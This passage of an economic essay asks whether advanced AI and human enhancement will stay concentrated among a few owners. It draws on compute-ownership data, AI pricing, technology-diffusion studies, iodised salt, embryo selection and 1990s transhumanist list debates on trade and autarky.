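Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models using METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long, so when the best open model can manage a seven-hour task, the best closed one can manage a task of about twelve hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours.

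If closed models improved twice as fast, the same 4.4-month lag would give a ratio of about 3, so open-weight developers can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what their models can do. Secrecy would also raise the ratio. At the present pace, if a company's private model were two months ahead of its public one, the ratio between the private model and the best open model would be about 2.2 instead of 1.74.

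## Has computing power stayed in cheap machines?

Witham supported his argument about sellers by claiming that "most of the MIPS are in the cheap computers." MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, a measure of processor speed. He wrote that one might instead expect whoever has the most computing power to earn more from it, buy more, and before long own most of the total. That would be the reinvestment loop with processors in place of implants.

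### Calculators, PCs and mainframes

Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, estimated how much computing power the world had between 1986 and 2007. They multiplied the number of devices of each type by the typical performance of one device. They treated general-purpose computers, whose users decide what to run, separately from chips built into things like microwaves and CD players.

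Pocket calculators had 41% of the world's general-purpose computing power in 1986, and personal computers had 86% by 2000, according to Science News' *The numbers prove it*. *No kidding* (2011), a blog post, quotes a summary that puts the 1986 shares at 33% for PCs, 17% for servers and 9% for game consoles. The table shows the shares in 2007, first by what the machines could do and then adjusted for hours of use.

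| Type of machine | Share of capacity, 2007 | Share weighted by hours of use, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handhelds | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |

Witham was therefore almost certainly right about capacity. He was also writing around the time its growth peaked. Hilbert and López's original paper, which Leitl (2011) copied into *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, found that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 88% in 1998, more than in any other year of the period it covered.

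He would have been wrong in 1986 if he had meant the work computers actually did. Servers and mainframes had only 17% of computing capacity that year, but 89% after Hilbert and López adjusted for hours of use, because companies kept them running while most calculators sat unused. By 2007 the adjusted share had fallen to 11%. That figure may be too low, since the researchers counted the hours people spent with a machine and not how hard its processor was working.

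The figures are also broken down by type of machine, not by owner. A bank with 50,000 office PCs owns a lot of computing power, all of it in cheap computers. But no one owned close to a majority of the world's PCs.

### Who owns the AI chips

AI companies now do most of their computing on specialised chips, many descended from the graphics chips in game machines. By 2007, graphics chips had far more raw capacity than all general-purpose computers combined. Gamers had paid for much of the design work, as Witham's argument would predict, but the most powerful versions now go to data centres.

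Epoch AI measures this computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and Meta's at about a tenth. No single company owns most of the supply, but ownership of AI computing power is far more concentrated than ownership of PCs ever was.

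AI computing power is also concentrated in two countries. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's total and China about 15%.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the record was 80,000 H100-equivalents. It lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the current record holder, with 1,475,000. A slightly older Epoch AI summary puts the capital cost of a site in Indiana with about 700,000 H100-equivalents at $35 billion, or roughly $50,000 for each H100-equivalent.

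Building such a site costs even more without the best chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre that cost $6.4 billion and has as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent.

These estimates have large gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. It assigns chips to the company that owns them, regardless of location, and puts a significant minority under "Other". It also compares chips by their maximum speed, although some are much better than others at a particular job. These limitations are unlikely to overturn the finding of high concentration, but they make changes of a few percentage points, such as the rise from 63% to 71%, less certain.

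### What phones and laptops add

Epoch AI's figures leave out the processors in people's homes and pockets. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) tried to include them in a rough calculation in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*. He guessed that all the world's computers could do 10 billion TOPS (trillions of simple operations per second). He attributed only 4% of this capacity to data centres and other heavily used systems, but thought they did about 80% of the actual computing.

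DeLong's figure for data centres is much too low. An H100 can do about 2,000 TOPS, so 20 million H100-equivalents can do about 40 billion TOPS, a hundred times his estimate for data centres and four times his estimate for the whole world. Phones and laptops could still come close, since a billion devices with 40 TOPS each would have the same capacity. The consulting firm Deloitte reports that manufacturers sold hundreds of millions of PCs and phones with AI chips in 2025 alone. Nobody seems to have a reliable count, so Witham's claim may or may not still be true of raw capacity.

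Computing work is very unlikely to have stayed in cheap machines. AI data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their maximum power, while phones are idle most of the day and would soon run out of battery if they weren't. Owners also have good security reasons not to let strangers use their phones. DeLong's desktop Mac spent five hours scanning and translating a French book, but few people have a steady supply of such jobs.

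### Using chips that somebody else owns

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware the leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
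| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google owned about three times as much AI computing power as OpenAI used, but its own laboratory may have had less available than OpenAI did. About half of Google's capacity went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's models. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 for its own models but has agreed to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

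Members of the public are even further from the hardware. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve around a billion people, or one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. This is enough because few of them need it at the same time. If each user owned an equal share of the chips, the hardware would sit idle most of the time, as phones do. Sharing makes each answer cheaper but leaves the chips with a few large owners.

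The loop that Witham dismissed may now be operating among AI companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a May illustration, Epoch AI supposed that Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and that their use grows a third faster than the total. Their share would then reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

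Epoch AI doubts that their computing power can keep quadrupling each year after that, because spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double annually. This also differs somewhat from the loop Witham had in mind, because both companies pay for their computing partly with revenue from customers. Their growth therefore depends on the mass market that he expected to spread the benefits.

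### Yesterday's best gets cheap quickly

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than computer prices did in Witham's day. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* cites official estimates that computer prices fell by 25 to 45% a year. After two years, the same money buys 3.3 times as much if prices fall 45% a year, and 25 to 100 times as much if they fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

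*The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required costlier models. The news site The Decoder reported that in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940 to run through a standard set of tests, twice as much as the company's previous best model, for a score 5.7% higher. In late 2025, running these tests on leading models cost between $859 and $1,498, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, although the tests may have changed since then.

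This premium did not last long for buyers who could wait. About six weeks after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which performed better at half the price per token. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Opus 5 also cost less in total for the work.

Paying for the highest setting also brings small gains. Users of Claude Fable 5.1 can choose among five effort settings, which determine how much text the model produces while working on a problem. Artificial Analysis found that going from the lowest setting to the highest takes 11 times as many tokens and raises the score from 58 to 66. The highest setting costs $3.76 per task, while the next one down costs $2.72 and scores 65.

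### What a home computer can run

A person with a good enough computer can run AI models without renting computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI's o1, the leading model in December 2024, scored 75% on a graduate-level science test. By July 2025 EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model that fits on one such card, scored 74%. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular tests.

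Memory is the main limit on which models people can run at home. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes, and a model with 32 billion parameters would fill all of it at one byte per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte frees memory for the model's computations but usually reduces quality somewhat. The largest open-weight models have many times more parameters, so most people cannot run them at home.

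This limit may be making home users wait longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, the developer Osman (2026) predicted that in about 18 months a model running on one RTX 5090 graphics card would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model. Since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, home users would be nearly two years behind the closed models. Phones have a similar delay. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release, though his comparison relies on one programming test.

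Home hardware is not especially cheap either. A $2,500 card that lasts four years costs $52 a month, not counting electricity or the rest of the computer. Memory could also become more expensive because data centres buy so much of it. Deloitte expected rising memory prices to weaken PC sales in 2026. The richest buyers would then raise costs for everyone else, as could happen with implant materials.

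### Twenty dollars a month

Suppose one person spends $20 a month on AI and a heavy user, perhaps a small company, spends $20,000. The table shows how many output tokens each budget buys if none is spent on input.

| Model | Price per million tokens | $20 buys | $20,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | $60 | 333,000 | 333 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, late 2026 | $0.50 | 40 million | 40 billion |
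| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | $40 | 500,000 | 500 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $80 | 250,000 | 250 million |

Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Luna is probably at least as good as o1, since a model small enough to run on a home computer had almost caught up with o1 in 2025. If so, $20 now buys 120 times as much work of that quality as it did two years ago, slightly more than the 100-fold increase that a 10-fold annual fall in price would give.

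The same $20 buys only 1.5 times as many tokens from one of today's best models as it did from o1, although each token is worth more because the model is much better. It also buys little difficult work. At Fable 5.1's highest setting, $20 would pay for about five of Artificial Analysis's test tasks, while the heavy user could pay for about 5,300.

The heavy user gets a thousand times as many tokens in every row because the budget is a thousand times larger. Price cuts therefore leave this ratio unchanged but widen the absolute gap, from 333 million tokens to 500 million for the best models and to 40 billion for the cheap one.

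More tokens don't bring proportionally more benefit, though. The person with $20 gets the same model as the heavy user and will spend the money on their most important questions. The heavy user can buy speed and volume, but not an answer a thousand times better, since extra effort brings only small gains. Fast mode is up to 2.5 times as quick, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand AI agents at once. The extra money is most useful for a large project that many agents can share, and much less useful for advice on a contract.

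### The owner sets the terms

Witham's analogy is more accurate about who can use computing power than about who owns it. Ordinary people can use some of the world's most powerful AI systems for a few dollars, but a handful of companies own most of the chips. People who rent AI depend on the owner's prices and rules, which can change within weeks, whereas somebody who bought a PC in 1998 could keep using it whatever the manufacturer did next.

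When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only about two weeks, then require subscribers to buy credits until the company had enough capacity, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 is now included in Anthropic's Pro plan, and its price for developers is 20% lower than its predecessor's. OpenAI offers individuals GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT only on plans that cost $100 or $200 a month, and limits how many messages they can send. Developers can instead pay as they go, at $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list.

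AI companies also rent chips. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the likely cause. If chips stay scarce, their owners can earn more from the highest bidders, and small customers may lose access to the best models even while older ones keep getting cheaper.

Competition limits what any one owner can do, and open-weight models limit owners even if they all act together. If every owner stopped renting out its best models, people with a good gaming card could still run models that are 6 to 12 months behind, or perhaps nearly two years behind if Osman is right. At the pace of improvement Mozilla measured, a lag of 6 to 12 months means the owners' models can handle tasks 2 to 4.5 times as long as those the open models can handle, and a lag of 22 months means 16 times as long.

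## How quickly have aids to thought reached people who started behind?

A trailing AI developer can study and copy the leader's products, but most people who start behind are customers, who have to wait until a product is available where they live at a price they can afford. In the September 1998 debate, Sandberg argued that this wait was getting shorter.

Sandberg described the S-shaped path that new technologies usually follow. At first, only technophiles, rich people who like novelties and a few specialised workplaces use a technology. The number of users then climbs steeply, and levels off once a large share of people have it. He pointed to a *Forbes* chart on which newer technologies started to spread sooner after their invention and then spread faster. Mobile phones in Sweden fitted the pattern. He expected access to become more equal if the trend continued.

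He warned that shorter waits may not be enough if new technologies also appear faster. If the wait falls from ten years to five, but a new generation of the product comes out every year instead of every four years, the people waiting will be five generations behind instead of two and a half.

A chart of users also leaves out how much each user gets from the technology. Access to computers and the internet was growing so fast that Sandberg expected the main divide to become people's ability to use them, meaning their education, critical thinking and skill at finding useful information in large amounts of data.

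Vinge replied that geography would matter much less in future. He thought something like a "third world" might spread through every country, "perhaps even city block by city block", and that this would cause acute social strains. National averages would not show such a gap. If half the people in each of two countries have an enhancement, the averages are the same, even though neighbours within each country may differ greatly.

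Vinge also doubted that latecomers would keep the advantage they had sometimes had in the past, when rich regions were slow to replace equipment they had already paid for and poorer ones could start with the newest kind. He expected new technology to become so much better and so easy to install that even owners of expensive old systems would have to switch at once.

### Shorter delays and a wider gap in use

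The most thorough cross-country test of Sandberg's claim is Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), which tracks how 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the internet, spread through 139 countries. Many of the technologies, such as tractors and steel furnaces, have little to do with thinking, but the list includes most of the main tools for communication and computing.

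Comin and Mestieri estimated an adoption lag and an intensity of use for each technology in each country. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived, compared with the average for 17 Western countries (including Japan). For example, two countries might both have telephones within twenty years of their invention, but one might end up with three times as many lines for the size of its economy.

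Comin and Mestieri used the shape of the growth curve to estimate when a technology reached a country and how intensively it was used there. Use of a technology rises steeply at first and then grows more slowly. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived there recently. Once the curves of two countries have straightened out, the remaining distance between them reflects the difference in intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri also allowed for bigger and richer economies buying more of everything.

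The table shows their averages for the technologies closest to aids to thought.

| Technology | Invented | Average delay | Intensity of use compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Modern post | 1840 | 43 years | 73% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

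Each row covers a different set of countries, so small differences between rows mean little. The clearer trends across all 25 technologies imply that something invented in 1820 reached Western countries after a delay of about 37 years and other countries after 79. For something invented in 1983, the delays are about 11 and 14 years. The gap in timing therefore shrank from 42 years to about 3, as Sandberg claimed, and the ratio between the delays fell from 2.2 to 1.3.

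The gap in use widened. The same trends imply that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, but a technology from 1983 only 24% as intensively. The gap still widened at nearly the same rate when Comin and Mestieri let demand for technology rise faster than income, to allow for the possibility that poor people simply buy less technology. Comin concluded in a 2016 paper for Brookings that although new technologies are present everywhere, people are wrong to think that poor countries use them as much as rich ones do.

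### What the two gaps did to incomes

In 1820, average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world. By 2000, it was 7.2 times as high. Incomes outside the West rose almost fivefold over the same period, so people there became much richer but still fell further behind the West, in both relative and absolute terms.

Comin and Mestieri used their estimates in a model of economic growth to see how much of the widening income gap the spread of technology could explain. In the model, the income ratio grew 2.95-fold, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Longer delays accounted for about half of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, the shrinking delays would have brought incomes closer together if nothing else had changed. If the gap in use had also stayed at its level before the Industrial Revolution, the income ratio in 2000 would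 have been almost the same as in 1820.

Under the imitation-lag formula, a country three years behind a frontier that grows by 2% a year should be only about 6% poorer than the leader. Short delays therefore can't explain most of a sevenfold difference, but differences in use are large enough to do so.

This does not prove that low use of technology keeps countries poor. Bad roads, weak schools or a corrupt government could reduce both a country's income and its use of new machines, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why the gap in use widened. But their results are a reason to distrust forecasts about enhancement based only on how soon a product arrives. A country might get its first thinking aids three years after the leader and decades later still have only a quarter as many, relative to the size of its economy.

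### Have mobile networks reversed the trend?

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (a United Nations agency), gives more reason for hope. It adds six newer technologies, including three generations of mobile network. The average delay for 4G, which came into commercial use in 2009, was only two years.

Fink and colleagues found that the gap in use had widened for technologies invented before 1990 but narrowed for later ones. By their measure, developing countries used 2G networks 110% as intensively as advanced economies, 3G networks 98% and 4G networks 135%. They take this as compelling evidence of leapfrogging, in which poorer countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones.

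But their data for mobile networks record how many people live within range of a signal, and some of those people may have no phone or be unable to afford much data. So the figures show that access has become more equal, as Sandberg predicted, but not that use has. For the internet, where the data do measure use, Fink and colleagues put the average intensity of use at about 44% of the level in advanced economies.

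The evidence after 1990 is also thin. It comes from three closely related technologies, and only 98 of the 251 country-network pairs gave estimates precise and plausible enough to keep. In the same data, delays fell faster in advanced economies than in developing ones, the reverse of the earlier trend. Fink and colleagues advise caution about that result because it relies on only 12 observations from advanced economies.

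### An enhancement in the salt

Iodised salt is the best historical case of a cheap mass enhancement. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and if a pregnant woman gets too little, her child's brain can suffer permanent damage. Where soil and water contain little iodine, this lowers the intelligence of the whole population. Adults who lack iodine often develop a goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck.

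American companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2013) uses the sudden change as a natural experiment. If iodine raises intelligence, people born after 1924 should do better than people born just before, but only in places that had lacked iodine.

They found those places in the medical records of the First World War, when army doctors had counted goitres among recruits from 151 regions. They then studied almost two million white men born between 1921 and 1927 who joined the army around the time of the Second World War. Most of these men's test scores were missing, but the records listed who went into the Air Forces, which got recruits with higher scores. From February 1942, three-quarters of the men sent there had to have scores above the median.

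In the regions with the least iodine, a man born after salt was iodized was 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points more likely to join the Air Forces, which took about 14% of recruits overall. Feyrer and colleagues concluded from the average scores in each branch that iodine had raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Discover's *How Adding Iodine to Salt Boosted Americans' IQ* puts the average national gain at 3.5 points.

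The change in who joined the Air Forces is stronger evidence than the estimated number of IQ points. Converting assignments into test scores requires several assumptions, and the share of all recruits assigned there fell from 33% in 1941 to 4% in 1943. Still, a review of 18 other studies found a similar difference, 13.5 points, between people with and without enough iodine, although such simple comparisons cannot rule out other causes.

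Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2020) found that iodised salt also raised incomes by 11%. *When It Rains It Pours* compared people whose mothers had access to iodised salt during pregnancy with slightly older people, in states with more and less iodine deficiency.

Iodine narrowed the absolute gap in ability because nearly all the benefit went to people who had started behind. A child whose mother already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more.

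Iodine also created a new gap between generations, because it came too late to help the brains of people already born. A sudden supply of iodine can also make a long-deprived thyroid gland dangerously overactive. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that this caused at least 10,000 deaths between 1925 and 1942, mostly among older people in the regions where children gained most.

### Who put the iodine there?

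Witham could have used iodised salt as an example. Michigan had one of the worst goitre problems in the country, and its salt makers first considered producing a special salt for local customers. But keeping that salt separate would have cost too much, and they saw a bigger market nationwide, so they decided to sell iodised salt across the country. Morton, the largest producer, began doing this in the autumn of 1924 and advertised heavily. By 1930, iodised salt made up 89% of salt sales in Michigan.

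But doctors and medical researchers started it, not the companies. Army doctors discovered how common goitre was, and experiments on schoolchildren showed that iodine could shrink it. Switzerland introduced iodised salt in 1922. That year a Michigan doctor, David Murray Cowie, proposed copying the Swiss, and the state's medical society began a campaign of public lectures. A committee of doctors then had to persuade the salt makers, who doubted they could make money from iodised salt.

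Public health workers therefore supplied the evidence and much of the demand, and the companies supplied nearly everything else. Nobody knows how far iodised salt would have spread with only one of these groups. Competition on price probably played little part, since Morton's rivals often copied its price list. Customers bought the salt to avoid goitre. It is not clear that anyone at the time suspected a link with intelligence, so the cognitive benefit may have been unintended.

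Elsewhere, the spread was much slower. In China, only 30% of salt had added iodine in 1990, but this rose to 96% within ten years. India banned the sale of salt without added iodine for eating in 2006. Feyrer and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that 1.88 billion people were still getting too little iodine, 90 years after the Swiss programme began. A low price makes it possible for an enhancement to reach everyone, but someone still has to organise its distribution.

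### Choosing embryos

Genetic enhancement resembles iodine in that people who miss it before birth cannot get it later. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton biologist Lee Silver imagined rich parents buying better genes for their children, who would grow up to do the same for theirs. By 2350, a genetically enriched tenth of Americans would run the economy, and they would eventually become a separate species from everyone else.

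Sandberg thought such forecasts ignored the spread of technology. Genetic differences build up over generations, so a lasting upper class could form only if the technology took much longer to spread than the few decades between parents and children. He considered this highly unlikely.

Suppose each generation of genetic enhancement adds 5 IQ points, children inherit the whole gain, and a generation lasts 30 years. If poorer families get the technology ten years after rich ones, their descendants are never more than one round behind, so the gap never exceeds 5 points. If they wait 90 years, the gap reaches 15 points. Enhanced and unenhanced people would become separate species, as Silver imagines, only if the delay lasted many centuries. But even a ten-year delay leaves every child born to a poorer family in those years behind for life.

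Parents can already buy a weak form of this enhancement. During IVF, a laboratory can test several embryos, calculate a score for each from thousands of genetic variants, and let the parents choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. The test does not change any embryo, so the gain depends on how many there are and how good the prediction is:

expected gain = i × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, r is the correlation between their scores and their IQs, and i is how many standard deviations the highest score in the group lies above the average. If s is 10 points and r is 0.2, the expected gain is about 2.3 points with five embryos, 3.1 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

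Karavani and colleagues (2019) reached a similar figure, about 2.5 points, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. But with ten embryos and the numbers above, the chosen child would have a lower IQ than the family's average embryo about 38% of the time. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the genetic data come from Europeans.

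In October 2024, *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to screen 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and claimed an average gain of more than six IQ points. More than a dozen couples had used the service. Few couples produce close to 100 embryos. With five, a test of the same quality would add less than three points. Parents also have to pay for IVF, which, like implant surgery, takes many hours of skilled medical work.

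This enhancement is expensive, has few buyers and does very little. Iodised salt costs almost nothing and added about five times as much to the IQ of children in iodine-deficient regions. The gap the enhancement creates is currently too small to see in most families, but Silver's forecast could still come true if the technology became far more powerful and stayed just as expensive.

### Who uses AI?

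AI chatbots spread faster than any technology in Comin and Mestieri's data. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States produced more than 70% of the traffic to generative AI services at launch, about 25% a month later and around 20% after that. By mid-2023, ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million monthly users.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its ChatGPT traffic per person was at first more than 50 times that of the rest of the world, and later less than six times. The absolute gap per person probably still grew, because ChatGPT started from nothing and the gap would have shrunk only if total traffic had grown less than about fourfold.

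The relative gap has since narrowed much more slowly, if at all. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "global South". The figures for the first half were 22.9% and 13.1%. The difference grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, while the ratio stayed at about 1.75.

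Differences within a country can be larger, as Vinge expected. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American adults with a postgraduate degree said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with no education beyond high school, a ratio of 2.9. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions. Still, many American adults had not used ChatGPT, even though it was developed in their country and free to try.

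How much people use AI also varies more than whether they use it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a country with 1% more income per person typically used Claude, its AI model, 0.7% more per person. At that rate, people in a country ten times as rich use Claude about five times as much. These figures cover only one company's product, which Anthropic does not offer everywhere. But we would expect a similar pattern from the price alone, since a subscription of $20 a month takes 0.3% of an income of $80,000 a year and 10% of an income of $2,400.

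Skill at using AI is harder to measure. Anthropic found in January 2026 that the sophistication of Claude's answers closely matched that of the prompts, so users in countries with more advanced prompts also got more advanced answers. Some of this is harmless, since a person with a simple question usually wants a simple answer. But a user who doesn't know what to ask for may get much less from the same model, and a lower price would not fix that.

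## Would enhanced people go on trading with unenhanced ones?

Low prices help only people who have some money, so unenhanced people also need something to sell. Economists usually use the principle of comparative advantage to explain how they could have something to offer even if enhanced people were better at every kind of work. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade when they differ in how much of one good each must give up to produce another.

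### Programs and meals

Suppose an enhanced woman can write 100 computer programs or cook 20 meals in an hour, while an unenhanced man can write one program or cook two meals. She is a hundred times faster at programming and ten times faster at cooking. But each meal takes her three minutes, in which she could have written five programs. In the time he takes to cook a meal, he could have written half a program. So both gain if he cooks for her and she gives him more than half a program but fewer than five for each meal.

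If a meal trades for two programs, he can cook two meals in an hour and exchange them for four programs, which would have taken him four hours to write. She spends 2.4 minutes writing them and saves the six minutes she would have spent cooking. The table shows what an hour's work buys each of them if they spend everything on programs or everything on meals.

| Price of a meal | His hour buys | Her hour buys | Ratio |
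|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 program or 2 meals | 100 programs or 20 meals | 100 in programs, 10 in meals |
| 0.5 programs | 1 program or 2 meals | 100 programs or 200 meals | 100 |
| 2 programs | 4 programs or 2 meals | 100 programs or 50 meals | 25 |
| 5 programs | 10 programs or 2 meals | 100 programs or 20 meals | 10 |

Trade can raise the unenhanced man's hourly income from one program to at most ten, while the enhanced woman earns 100. It may widen the gap between them. At a price of two programs per meal, the ratio of her income to his falls from 100 to 25 if they both want programs, but rises from 10 to 25 if they both want meals. The absolute gap shrinks from 99 programs to 96 in the first case and grows from 18 meals to 48 in the second. Trade never leaves him worse off, but she may gain more than he does.

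The price depends largely on how many enhanced and unenhanced people there are. If a few enhanced people can choose among billions of unenhanced cooks, the cooks compete until a meal sells for about half a program, and almost all the gain goes to the enhanced. If enhanced people want more meals than unenhanced people can make, some enhanced people have to cook, and the price rises to five programs. So unenhanced people get better terms when enhancement is common than when it is rare.

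### Witham's "personal currency"

Witham expected a similar change in price. In his reply to Sandberg, he imagined a "Power", the list's word for a superhuman being, who has just got ahead of everybody else. She finds human goods and services very cheap, while people can rarely afford hers. He thought this trade imbalance would eventually shift the balance of "personal currency" back towards ordinary people, who would "catch up to some extent".

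He seems to have had exchange rates in mind. Suppose the enhanced woman pays in her own currency and a meal at first costs 0.6 programs. She buys many meals, but the cooks buy few of her programs, so they accumulate currency they can spend only on what she sells. Eventually they ask for more of it per meal. If the price of a meal rises to three programs, a cook's hourly income rises from 1.2 programs to 6.

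This gain happens only once, and it is limited because she would rather cook for herself than give more than five programs for a meal. Trade can also balance between people with very different incomes. When she trades four programs for two meals, neither person owes the other anything, but she still earns 25 times as much per hour.

If she keeps improving, trade can keep the ratio of her income to his from rising when she gets better only at programming, but not when she also gets better at cooking, the work he sells. Suppose she learns to write 200 programs an hour but still cooks only 20 meals. Cooking a meal now takes her as long as writing ten programs, so she would trade up to ten programs for one of his meals. His income can then rise to 20 programs an hour, and the smallest possible ratio is still 10. If she doubles her cooking speed too, the most she would trade for a meal remains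 five programs, and the smallest possible ratio rises to 20.

He can catch up further only by becoming more productive, and his extra income from trade can help him pay for training or equipment. If his cooking then gets 10% faster every year, he will match her present speed in about 24 years, though she may be faster by then.

Witham thought that leaders had a selfish reason to help others improve. That is true if the cook learns to make four meals an hour, since the programmer can then probably buy them for fewer programs. But suppose he instead learns to write ten programs an hour and can still cook only two meals in that time. He now gives up five programs to cook a meal, just as she does, so neither gains from trading. He is better off, but she can no longer get meals for fewer than five programs each. She would benefit only if he also wrote programs she couldn't write or discovered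 something useful to her.

### Leaving the world economy

Some list members thought advanced technology would let people do without trade. In September 1996, Dan Clemmensen argued that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, could make almost anything locally for less than the cost of transporting it. He thought anyone with a design, some matter and some energy could drop out of the global economy and still live lavishly by the standards of the time. He expected the existing economy to collapse.

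Hanson replied that such a life might be poor compared with staying in the economy. He pointed out that he and Clemmensen could already live as mountain men, with guns and flashlights, but did not. If the population exploded, there might also be too little land and sunlight for everyone to be self-sufficient, and people with weak military technology might lose their property.

Clemmensen answered that people might trade designs informally, as cooks trade recipes. Hanson thought privately owned designs might be so much better that people would pay for them. He also estimated that production, including the labour to run it, made up only about 15% of American GDP, with the rest going to things such as inventing, designing and marketing products. If production became free and everything else cost the same, people could buy only about 18% more. He conceded that intelligent machines might eventually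 make life easy for someone who dropped out, but he did not expect early nanotechnology to do so.

*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2001) later made this a general criticism of futurists. Autarky means economic self-sufficiency. Hanson suggested that human minds evolved in small, largely independent tribes, so people underestimate how much of their wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. His examples included space colonies, factories that could make anything, and a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly improves so fast that it takes over everything. Such a group would need a technology it could keep advancing without help from the rest of the economy, and Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen one.

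His best evidence was that regions isolated from one another had historically grown more slowly, and that nobody was hurrying to build self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea, although that would be easier than building them in space. He accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that traded, and the trading groups remained far ahead.

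AI has since weakened part of Hanson's case. He doubted that anyone would soon build single programs with broad common sense, and today's chatbots are such programs. But their developers still depend on other people, because the chatbots learn from text that billions of people wrote and the developers often rent their chips from other companies. The developers could become much less dependent if AI and robots learned to do their suppliers' work.

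### Partners, novelty and infrastructure

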